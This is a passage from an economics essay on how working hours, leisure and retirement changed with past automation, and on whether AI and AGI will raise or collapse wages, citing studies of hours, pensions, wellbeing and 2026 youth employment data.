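| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 | 1,799 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 | 1,343 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 | 1,541 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 | 1,507 |

The apparent rise in France since 2000 comes from the change of source, because the OECD puts French hours in 2000 at 1,542. For the United States and Germany, the two sources differ by at most two hours.

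The figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job, including part-timers. Results from the two methods differ by 161 hours for Denmark in 2000, so the spread of part-time work explains some of the measured fall in hours.

Factory workers also started with unusually long weeks. Ramey and Francis (2009) calculate that American workers as a whole averaged 53 hours a week in 1900, and farm workers only 46, partly because farm work was seasonal. A hired man who left a farm for a factory in 1900 probably worked more hours than before. By 2005 the average for all workers was just under 38.

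About a third of the fall in the 14 countries came between 1913 and 1929, when the average week dropped from 57 hours to 48. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, promoted the eight-hour day, and unions and workers who had recently gained the vote pressed governments for it. Later cuts came more often as days off. According to Our World in Data's *Working more than ever*, a second day off each week became typical in the 1940s. Americans had 4 days of holiday a year in 1870 and 20 in 2000, while holidays in Germany rose from 13 days to more than 42.

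Americans worked fewer hours in 1938 (1,756 a year) than they do now. The government had urged employers to share out scarce work during the Depression, and much of the extra free time was therefore lost work.

### Why higher pay can shorten or lengthen the week

When a machine lets a worker produce more per hour and his pay rises with it, each hour off costs him more in lost wages. That gives him a reason to work longer, which economists call the substitution effect. But he is also richer and can afford more time off, which is the income effect. Hours fall if the income effect is stronger.

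Suppose a worker has 100 waking hours a week and needs $200 a week for food and rent. After setting aside that $200, he takes 60 per cent of what his 100 hours could earn as free time. At $10 an hour, his time is worth $1,000. That leaves $800 after necessities, and he takes $480 of it as free time, or 48 hours. His working week is therefore

40 + (120 ÷ hourly wage)

| Hourly wage | Free hours | Hours worked | Weekly pay |
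|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 48 | 52 | $520 |
| $20 | 54 | 46 | $920 |
| $80 | 58.5 | 41.5 | $3,320 |

A hypothetical tax separates the two effects. If his wage doubled to $20 but the government took $520 a week from him, 52 hours of work would buy exactly what it did before. He would choose to work 61.6 hours, because each hour off would lose him $20 in pay instead of $10. If the government then returned the $520, he would cut his week by 15.6 hours, to 46.

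The first doubling of his wage shortens his week by 6 hours, but the next two doublings together shorten it by only 4.5. He never works less than 40 hours, however high his wage. If he had no necessities to pay for, the two effects would cancel and he would work 40 hours at any wage. Someone with different tastes would behave differently, but the example shows how hours could fall quickly while workers were poor and then level off.

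Studies of lottery winners measure the income effect more cleanly, because a prize makes people richer without raising their wage. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites two of these studies. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues found that winners earned about $10 less for each extra $100 of unearned income. In the United States, Golosov and colleagues found that they earned about $50 less. Both studies found that people use some of their extra money to work less, but the gap between the estimates shows that economists don't know the size of this effect very well.

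### Leisure after housework and school

The fall in hours per worker exaggerates the gain in free time if more people take jobs, stay longer in school or do more housework. Ramey and Francis therefore started with the 168 hours in a week, subtracted 77 for sleep, meals and other personal care, and then subtracted time spent on paid work, commuting, school and housework. They counted the rest as leisure. The table gives their estimates for Americans in hours per week.

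| Age | 1900 | 1940 | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 18–24 | 37.6 | 41.3 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| 25–54 | 32.5 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 32.2 |
| 55–64 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| 65 and over | 47.9 | 54.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Everyone 14 and over | 36.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 40.6 |

Over the century the average person gained less than 4 hours of free time a week. Only people over 64 gained a lot, and people aged 25 to 54 gained nothing. Men in that age group worked fewer hours for pay, but women worked more. Employed men also went from about 3 hours of housework a week to 16. For young people, school took up most of the time they no longer spent working.

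Other researchers found bigger gains in leisure. The economic historian Robert Fogel compared male heads of household in 1880 and 1995, but he used factory schedules for the earlier working hours and assumed that men's housework had stayed at two hours a day. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that leisure rose by 4 to 9 hours a week between 1965 and 2003 alone for adults under 65, depending on what they counted as leisure. Much of the difference comes from child care, which Ramey and Francis count mostly as housework. Ramey and Francis also changed their own estimate after the 2006 draft of *A Century of Work and Leisure*, which found leisure per person about the same as in 1900.

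In a 1985 survey, Americans rated their enjoyment of various activities out of ten. Work scored 7.0, watching television 7.8 and cleaning the house 4.9. It makes sense to count housework separately, because a man who swapped an hour at the office for an hour of cleaning would probably enjoy his day less.

More seriously, this measure counts an unemployed person's empty day as leisure. By these estimates, the average American had an hour more leisure a week in 1940, when millions of people still couldn't find work, than in 2005.

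Other countries also show this stability in the middle of life. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, used surveys from 160 countries and found no general fall in hours among people aged 20 to 59 as countries grew richer. Men's hours fell and women's paid hours rose, and in many regions the two changes cancelled out. American women were partly exchanging unpaid work for paid work, which gave them an income of their own but not more leisure.

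### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

John Maynard Keynes expected far more free time than this. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. People would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do. He warned of technological unemployment but called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He also thought machines were about to transform farming. American farmers were then buying their first row-crop tractors.

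Keynes was right about growth. American productivity in 2005 was 5.6 times its 1930 level, and British output per person in 2011 was about five times that of 1931. But British men still worked 1,840 hours a year in 2011, down from 2,500 in 1931, whereas the fifteen-hour week he predicted would come to 780 hours a year.

Economists have offered several explanations. Keynes may have overestimated how much people would cut their hours as their incomes rose. New products gave people new things to want, and advertising encouraged them to buy. People also compare themselves with their neighbours, so a pay rise for everyone may leave no one feeling richer. Keynes had considered this last possibility and wrote that the desire for superiority "may indeed be insatiable", but he expected most people to lose interest in it.

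Crafts (2021) adds in *The 15-Hour Week* that people have to save for retirement. Based on the death rates and retirement ages of each year, a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011. Someone who expects sixteen years without wages has good reason to keep working full time at age 40.

The gain in time looks much larger over a whole life. Crafts calculates that the waking hours a man could expect to spend outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, from about 169,000 to 268,000.

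| Source of the extra time | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Living longer in retirement | 51,370 | 52% |
| Retiring earlier | 17,060 | 17% |
| Fewer working hours before retirement | 30,370 | 31% |
| Total | 98,800 | 100% |

Housework took up about a third of the extra time, so leisure alone rose by 42 per cent. Crafts thinks that Keynes, using the life expectancy experts forecast in his day, would have predicted a 53 per cent rise in leisure and housework together, slightly less than the actual rise. For leisure alone, he would have predicted a rise of about 57 per cent.

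This makes Keynes look more accurate than he was, because he wrote about the working week and Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about old age. The gain is also unequal. In 2011 a 20-year-old man with a degree could expect 19.2 years of retirement, compared with 13.7 for one with no qualifications.

The pattern is the same in the United States. Ramey and Francis estimate that people born in 2000 will have nearly 50 per cent more leisure from age 14 onwards than people born in 1890. Most of the increase comes from living longer, since leisure's share of all hours from that age rises only from 23.5 to 25.6 per cent.

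### Why older men stopped working

Most American men over 64 were working or looking for work in 1880, according to Costa's *The Evolution of Retirement* (1998). That proportion then fell steadily, and they are now a minority. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) reports that about 30 per cent of men aged 65 and over worldwide have jobs. In the late nineteenth century, many retirements were a few years of dependence on one's children, whereas retired people today usually support themselves and live independently for much longer (*Economic History of Retirement in the United States*).

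Social Security, the federal pension, can't have started this trend, because about half of the fall between 1880 and 1990 happened before the program made its first payments in 1940. Costa (1998), in *Income and Retirement*, puts 70 per cent of the fall before 1960.

Costa's main explanation is that older men could increasingly afford to stop working. Costa tested this in *Pensions and Retirement* (1995) by studying Union veterans of the American Civil War who later received federal pensions. A veteran could collect his pension while still working, so it made him richer without penalising him for working. Costa found that a 10 per cent larger pension raised the share of men out of the labour force by 7.3 per cent. If 30 per cent had stopped working, for example, the larger pension would raise that to about 32 per cent.

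This is good evidence that older men wanted to retire but lacked the money. However, pensions depended partly on disability, so men with larger pensions may also have been less able to work, and the estimate is reliable only if Costa adjusted properly for their health. She also suggests that later generations responded less to extra income. One reason may be that retirement had become more attractive in itself, as mass production helped make entertainment cheaper and more varied.

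The rival explanation is that industry pushed older workers out. Reformers in the early twentieth century spoke of an "industrial scrap heap" for men who could no longer keep up with the machines. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later argued that retirement was already common in 1900 and rose little before the 1930s. But they counted men who had been out of work for at least six months as retired. Jon Moen objected that many of these men were unemployed, and that a consistent count shows older men's labor force participation already falling in the late nineteenth century.

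Chulhee Lee's study of older factory workers in the same period gives more direct evidence for the scrap heap view. He found them concentrated in industries that suited them badly, with long days, intense work and heavy use of machinery. This fits what happened to the Midwestern farm workers who left the labour force in tractor counties during the 1920s.

Both explanations can be true of the same man. A 66-year-old weaver dismissed by a mill must look for other work if he has no savings, and the census counts him as unemployed. With a pension he may stop looking and be counted as retired. The pension explains why he stopped looking, but he didn't choose to leave the mill. So Costa's results show that income made retirement possible, but not how many men retired willingly.

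The move out of farming contributed as well. An ageing farmer could leave the ploughing to a son and still tend the chickens, while a factory worker usually had to work full days or stop altogether. But this shift can't explain most of the change. For example, if 80 per cent of older men on farms worked and 60 per cent of other older men did, a drop in the share living on farms from half to a tenth would lower the overall share at work only from 70 to 62 per cent. For that share to fall to a small minority, men both on and off farms must also have stopped working earlier.

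Some city workers could also reduce their hours gradually as they aged. Crafts cites average work weeks of 41 hours at age 65, 35 at 70 and 31 at 74 for London men who still had jobs around 1930.

Pensions also led to rules about when people had to stop working. Britain set its state pension age for men at 65 in 1928, and many employers adopted the same age for retirement. In a 1994 survey, 53 per cent of British men said their job had an upper age limit. A man who had to retire at 65 may have been glad to, but the fact that he retired doesn't show that he was.

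Gethin and Saez attribute older people's working less more to pensions than to income. Once they allow for pension coverage, a country's income no longer predicts how much its older people work. But rich countries are the ones that can afford generous pensions, so comparing countries with similar coverage removes the main way income could affect retirement. Their finding is therefore compatible with Costa's.

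### Health and life satisfaction without work

Retired and unemployed people both lack paid work, but they fare very differently. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares studies of both groups and of others who live without ordinary jobs.

| People studied | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New retirees | Surveys following the same people | About 70% changed little, 25% dipped and recovered, 5% improved |
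| Unemployed Germans who reached retirement age | The same people before and after | Life satisfaction rose, though income and routine hardly changed |
| Europeans passing their country's early retirement age | Before and after that age | Depression fell by 23% |
| Workers whose plants closed | Closures as a natural experiment | Depression rose almost four times as much in the United States as in Europe |

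Unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction and damages their mental health by more than the loss of income can explain, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. Their day-to-day mood suffers less. Unemployed people can spend more of the day on things they enjoy, and some studies find them about as cheerful on average as people with jobs.

The German result helps to explain why. These people had no job before or after their birthday, and their income stayed roughly the same. But afterwards others no longer expected them to work, and they could stop looking for a job. Relief from job applications may account for part of the improvement, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of stigma. But other evidence supports a role for stigma. Unemployment hurts people less when their partner or many of their neighbours are also out of work, even though jobs are then harder to find.

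Money still matters a great deal. In an Australian survey of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing better than anything else. More generous unemployment benefits in some American states reduced the effect of joblessness on suicide and self-reported health.

Retirement can also harm people. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different retirement rules and found that early retirement reduces memory and other mental abilities. The positive figures for new retirees come from people who lived at least eight years after retiring, so they leave out some of the sickest. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced out by bad health, job loss or the need to care for someone. These retirees are worse off mentally and physically than those who chose to retire, even after researchers allow for health and income.

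Averages can hide these people. Average life satisfaction in Britain between 2011 and 2015 was 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.85 at 70, higher than at any younger adult age. A displaced 62-year-old machinist who never found another job would be counted as retired in such a survey, and his answer would barely affect the average.

There is less direct evidence about shorter hours, but lottery winners show what people do when they can afford to work less. Between 85 and 89 per cent of the American and Swedish winners in the review's main studies kept working, though many of the Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. A shorter week avoids most of the harm of unemployment because people keep the income, routine and standing that come with a job. Evidence on volunteering also supports shorter hours, since older people who volunteer for only an hour or two a week report better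 health and more purpose. Some of that difference probably isn't due to the volunteering, however, because healthier people are more likely to volunteer.

Chan and colleagues chose and weighed the studies by their own judgement, and nearly all of the evidence comes from societies where most adults are expected to work. Within those limits, their best-supported finding is that choice matters, because this also holds among mothers at home, where those who wanted to be at home did well and those who wanted a job did worst of all.

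### How much of the free time came from machines

Machines shortened working hours only to the extent that they raised pay and people chose to take part of the gain as free time. Huberman and Minns found that between 1870 and 1900, men whose pay was 10 per cent higher worked about 1 per cent fewer hours a week. Between 1970 and 2000, the effect was roughly half as large.

American productivity rose about ninefold between 1900 and 2005. If pay rose equally fast, the earlier relationship between pay and hours implies that the working week would shorten by 21 per cent, and the later one implies 12 per cent. Weekly hours per worker actually fell by 28 per cent, so rising pay accounts for roughly two-fifths to three-quarters of the fall. Automation's share must be smaller, because better seed, schooling and management also raised productivity.

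The same method gives a rough figure for farm machinery. If machinery added 8 per cent to American output in 1954, as Steckel and White estimated, the resulting higher pay would have shortened a 40-hour week by about 20 minutes.

Laws, unions and the wider vote explain the sudden drop in working hours between 1913 and 1929 much better than higher pay does. For higher wages alone to cut the week from 57 hours to 48, they would have had to rise about fivefold in those sixteen years, and they rose far less. But these changes were easier to win in countries that had become productive enough to pay a living wage for eight hours' work.

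The evidence on unions is weaker than the evidence on law. Huberman and Minns found no clear effect of union membership before 1913, when few workers belonged to unions. After 1950, most of their estimates associate stronger unions with shorter hours, though one estimate for the working week associates them with longer hours. They also doubt that legislation did much to shorten hours in North America and Australia. Henning (2019) disputes this in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, using the history of New Zealand.

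Present-day comparisons between countries suggest that law plays a large role in working hours. In *Global Working Hours*, Gethin and Saez find that people in countries with the strictest workplace rules work about 20 per cent fewer hours than people in countries with none. High taxes go with shorter hours too, but this link disappears once they allow for working-time rules and the share of jobs with formal contracts. These are correlations, and a country whose people already want shorter hours may be more likely to pass such laws.

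Germany and the United States have access to much the same machines, yet in 2023 the average German worked 456 fewer hours than the average American. Since 1870, yearly hours have fallen by about 1,940 in Germany and 1,300 in the United States. Even if technology caused the entire American fall and an equal fall in Germany, about a third of the German fall must have had other causes, such as longer statutory holidays and more part-time work. This share is approximate because the OECD warns that its figures are better suited to comparisons over time than between countries.

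It is harder to tell how much automation contributed to retirement. In Crafts's figures for Britain, about half of the extra free time came from living longer in retirement, which owes more to medicine, public health and better living conditions than to machines that replaced workers. But higher productivity paid for pensions, which let people stop working in those extra years. Where older people have no pension, as in much of the world, many still work.

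## Whether the historical record carries over to AI

Workers got shorter weeks and pensions out of past machines mainly because employers still needed people for other work and had to pay them more to do it. Many people expect the same from AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. The known cases are a fair sample of what labour-saving technology does.
2. The conditions that made those cases end well still hold.
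3. AI is the same kind of thing as the earlier machines.

### A small and favourable sample

People arguing about automation keep returning to about six cases: spinning, weaving, bootmaking, telephone exchanges, the tractor and the cotton picker. Suppose all six ended well. If 40 per cent of such episodes generally ended badly, the chance of six good endings would be 0.6^6, or about 5 per cent. Six good endings therefore make a failure rate much above 40 per cent unlikely, but they are easily consistent with a rate of 20 or 30 per cent.

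The cases also overlap. Spinning and weaving belonged to one industry in one country, and people leaving tractor farms and cotton fields went into the same growing American economy. If only three of the cases are independent, the failure rate could, by the same reasoning, be as high as 63 per cent.

Most of the evidence comes from countries that grew rich, partly because those countries kept the records that economists now use. The recent results from Telangana and rural China are less encouraging, though those workers may yet find better work. The verdict also depends on when it is made. Someone judging the spinning machines in 1830 would have missed most of the rise in wages, which came later.

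Optimists have better evidence than these six cases. Thousands of lesser machines have taken over parts of people's work since 1800, and permanent mass unemployment has never followed. But throughout those two centuries there was plenty of work that machines couldn't do.

Displaced workers did well where other employers were hiring and they could reach and learn the new jobs. In the 1930s those conditions did not hold, and people moved back to farms. The conditions can hold in future only if people can still do some work better or more cheaply than machines, so the second premise depends largely on the third.

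### The horse

The tractor displaced people and more than 20 million horses and mules, and the animals were not put to other work. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of people as the most important factor of production would shrink in the same way that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming.

The comparison is uncomfortable because earlier machines had not reduced the overall demand for horses. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but carrying the extra goods to and from stations required more horses. Anyone judging horses' prospects in 1900 by the previous century would have been optimistic. The petrol engine ended this pattern because it could do nearly everything farmers and carriers used horses for.

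A horse also can't accept lower pay. Suppose its work is worth $150 a year and its feed and stabling cost $100. If cheap tractors reduce the value of its work to $80, the farmer loses $20 a year by keeping it, so he sells it or doesn't replace it when it dies. A hired man in the same position can accept less or look for a job in town, though he still needs enough to live on.

People who reject Leontief's comparison usually point to four differences between people and horses. People can learn new kinds of work, and customers sometimes prefer a human in a role, such as a waiter or a priest. Both of these help people keep earning wages. People can also own property and vote, which could support them even without wages.

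### If some work stays scarce

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) sets out the optimistic case. In the eighteenth century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers were in farming. Machines have since taken nearly all of those jobs, a change those workers would have expected to bring ruin. Yet real income per worker is now about 25 times as high, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income.

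According to the article, machines make whatever they produce cheap, so people spend their money on the things machines do badly. Farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4 because trucking, processing and shopkeeping still take a lot of labour. Computers have spread into almost every job, yet business investment in computers and software peaks at only about 4 per cent of output. By this reasoning, workers should hope that AI is much better than they are at the tasks it takes over.

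In a hypothetical example, treating a patient takes one hour of diagnosis and one hour of care, and people do both for $40 an hour. AI then takes over the diagnosis.

| Who diagnoses | Price of a treatment | Workers' share of the price | Treatments an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at $40 | $80.00 | 100% | 0.50 |
| AI, at $38 | $78.00 | 51% | 0.51 |
| AI, at 40 cents | $40.40 | 99% | 0.99 |

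The $38 machine takes half the work and leaves hardly anyone better off, much like so-so automation. The 40-cent machine almost doubles what an hour's pay can buy. But everyone gains only if the diagnosticians can move into care at the same pay and patients want twice as many treatments. Otherwise some diagnosticians have no work, or they crowd into care and lower the wage there. The article acknowledges that rapid job losses could overwhelm workers even if later generations gain.

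### If no work stays scarce

The optimistic argument depends on machines remaining unable to do some essential work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what would happen under artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with computing power. He assumes that this computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay fixed.

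People often cite Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage as reassurance that AI will leave work for humans. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. By the same logic, people would keep the tasks at which machines beat them by the least. Restrepo replies that if only people could do some bottleneck task, their fixed numbers would hold back the economy as machines multiplied. Automating that task would become increasingly valuable until it was worth the cost. Computers would therefore end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay with people alone.

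Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to replace him with computing power. His wage would stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero:

labour's share ≤ people's work ÷ (people's work + computing power)

Here people's work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it. If replacing all of it would take 100 units and computers supply another 100 units, workers get at most half of national income. If computers supply 9,900 units, workers get at most 1 per cent.

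That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates implying that all the world's computers could match the computing power of only 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. But this isn't very reassuring, because a computer may need far less computing power than a brain to do a particular job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

Restrepo also proves a more encouraging result: total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could work together without AGI and earn what they used to. The medical example shows why this argument works and when it doesn't.

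| What machines can do | Price of a treatment | Hourly wage | Treatments an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose for 40 cents, care for $10 | $10.40 | $10.00 | 0.96 |
| Either job for 40 cents | $0.80 | $0.40 | 0.50 |
| Either job for 40 cents, in a room that rents for $10 | $10.80 | $0.40 | 0.04 |

Once machines do both jobs for 40 cents, the wage is only 40 cents, but it still buys exactly as much treatment as it did before the machines. If each treatment also needs a room that costs $10, an hour's pay buys only 0.04 treatments, down from 0.44, because workers must compete with machines for the space.

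Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy, and he shows that wages and rents together would rise even if it didn't. But higher rents don't help tenants. Farm horses were in a similar position, since their feed took up land that could otherwise feed people.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh are more pessimistic in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can rise forever if there is always harder work left for people, but they collapse once machines can do everything, and may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Part of their disagreement with Restrepo is about the starting point for comparison. Just before full automation, people may earn a large premium for an essential task that nobody else can do, and Restrepo agrees that they would lose it. In the example, what an hour's pay buys collapses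 from 0.99 treatments the year before to 0.50, which is still no less than it bought before AI.

Wages could fall gradually or suddenly. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate each worker's easiest tasks first, and wages to change gradually. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and pay can drop at once.

### Which differences from horses would last

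In the past, the ability to learn new work helped displaced workers more than any other difference between them and horses. That ability helps only while people can learn a task sooner or more cheaply than machines can take it over, so it would not protect wages if machines could do everything.

Demand for human service could last longer. People still pay to watch human chess players, though computers play far better. Where customers want a person for his or her own sake, no amount of computing power can substitute, so the limit on wages doesn't apply. Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on a person, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked "the human touch". Few parents would. Nobody knows how much of their income people would spend on services they want from a person. Horses survive today largely in riding and racing, where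 customers want a horse, but that demand did not save most working horses.

Property could become more valuable as machines improve, but many people own little besides their ability to work. The sharecroppers of the 1930s show how badly people without land can fare when landowners no longer need them.

People could still vote for governments that would tax the owners of computing power and pay everyone an income, or treat computing power as a public resource, two options that Restrepo mentions. AI Frontiers offers the Swing riots as a hopeful precedent because they added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832, but that Act gave votes to the middle class and not to most working men. Governments have seldom compensated displaced workers, even when the economy depended on workers in general. Restrepo points out that if half of us stopped working today, "the economy would collapse", whereas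 under AGI we would not be missed. A strike would then threaten nobody, so people would have no political leverage except their votes.

### Automating the work that trains experts

AI could do harm long before it can do everything, by taking over the work through which beginners learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models beginners who do routine tasks for an expert and pick up skills that nobody can fully write down. They would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against what they will learn. They can offer only their labour, which becomes less useful when a machine does routine tasks.

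Output rises as soon as firms adopt the machine. But some beginners end up working for weaker experts, so they learn less and later teach less to the next beginners. This slows growth, and Ide shows that the loss can outweigh the immediate gain even if the number of junior jobs stays the same.

AI can also increase the number of beginners who learn from an expert. Suppose a leading lawyer needs ten juniors for a case, and AI cuts that to six. If she still takes one case at a time, four fewer people learn from her. If AI saves her enough time to take two at once, she trains twelve. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits the harmful outcome, in which fewer juniors are trained, but that evidence doesn't yet show where the displaced beginners go or whom they learn from.

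Few of the historical cases carried this risk. A girl who could no longer become a telephone operator missed out on a wage, but engineers didn't get their training by working as operators. A shortage of experts would matter less, though, if AI went on to do the experts' work too.

### Jobs in late 2026

So far AI seems to have hurt new workers more than established ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms covered grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. There was therefore no sign of widespread displacement.

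Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had cut hiring, but young workers left or lost these jobs at a lower rate than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks themselves.

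Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all this. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Among young workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points, which is not significant at the 5 per cent level. That adjustment may go too far, though, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

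The pattern in France is much the same. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not clearly differ at firms that used AI intensively. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year.

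These entrants would lose little if they easily found equally good work elsewhere, but American graduates apparently have not. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators seem to have adjusted more easily, since their overall employment hardly changed.

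In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the actual number was about 31.9 million, down about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 700,000 decline is the firmer figure, because the 1.5 million estimate assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at the earlier pace. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain some of the gap.

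Other researchers are more doubtful. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to explain the weak job market for young graduates. Statistics Canada's analysts found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for young people, but it was also weaker for less educated people, who tend to be less exposed.

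AI has directly caused few dismissals so far. Encoura, an education research company, reports that employers blamed AI for 23 per cent of the nearly 444,000 job cuts announced in the United States in the first half of 2026. That is about 100,000 jobs in a country with roughly 160 million workers, and some firms may have blamed AI rather than admit that sales were poor.

### Five decades for the tractor, a few years for AI

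AI is spreading much faster than the tractor did. Nearly fifty years after the first petrol tractors went on sale, fewer than half of American farms had one. A survey by Genre and Parpais (2026) of about 7,000 French firms found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, just over three years after ChatGPT came out.

However, a firm can try a chatbot for almost nothing, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor meant to use it. About a fifth of all the French firms reported that AI had already raised productivity, which is only 31 per cent of those using it. Tractor ownership reached a fifth of American farms in the late 1930s, so AI still appears to have spread about ten times faster by this stricter measure. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's speed because it leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI less.

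Employers may also overestimate how soon AI will change their workforce. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 14 per cent of respondents said AI had reduced employment at their organisations. A year earlier, 32 per cent had expected it to.

AI itself is also improving faster than the tractor did. The Farmall, which could weed a growing crop, came 23 years after the first petrol tractor, and farmers had to buy the new machine to benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software-engineering test on which the best AI score rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Customers can get improved AI models over the internet.

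McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that automation and other trends may force about 11 million Americans to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Eleven million is about 7 per cent of today's workers, which would be a faster shift than the move out of farming. The farm workforce shrank by about 6 million between 1910 and 1954, equal to 16 per cent of the whole US workforce in 1910, or less than 4 per cent a decade. Only about one in seven of the 11 million could move with little or no retraining, partly because roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

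The American farm workforce took 44 years to halve, and retirements and voluntary moves can absorb much of a decline that slow. If AI halves an office occupation in five years, employers probably can't make the cuts just by hiring fewer graduates, and many of the experienced workers who have kept their jobs so far would lose them.
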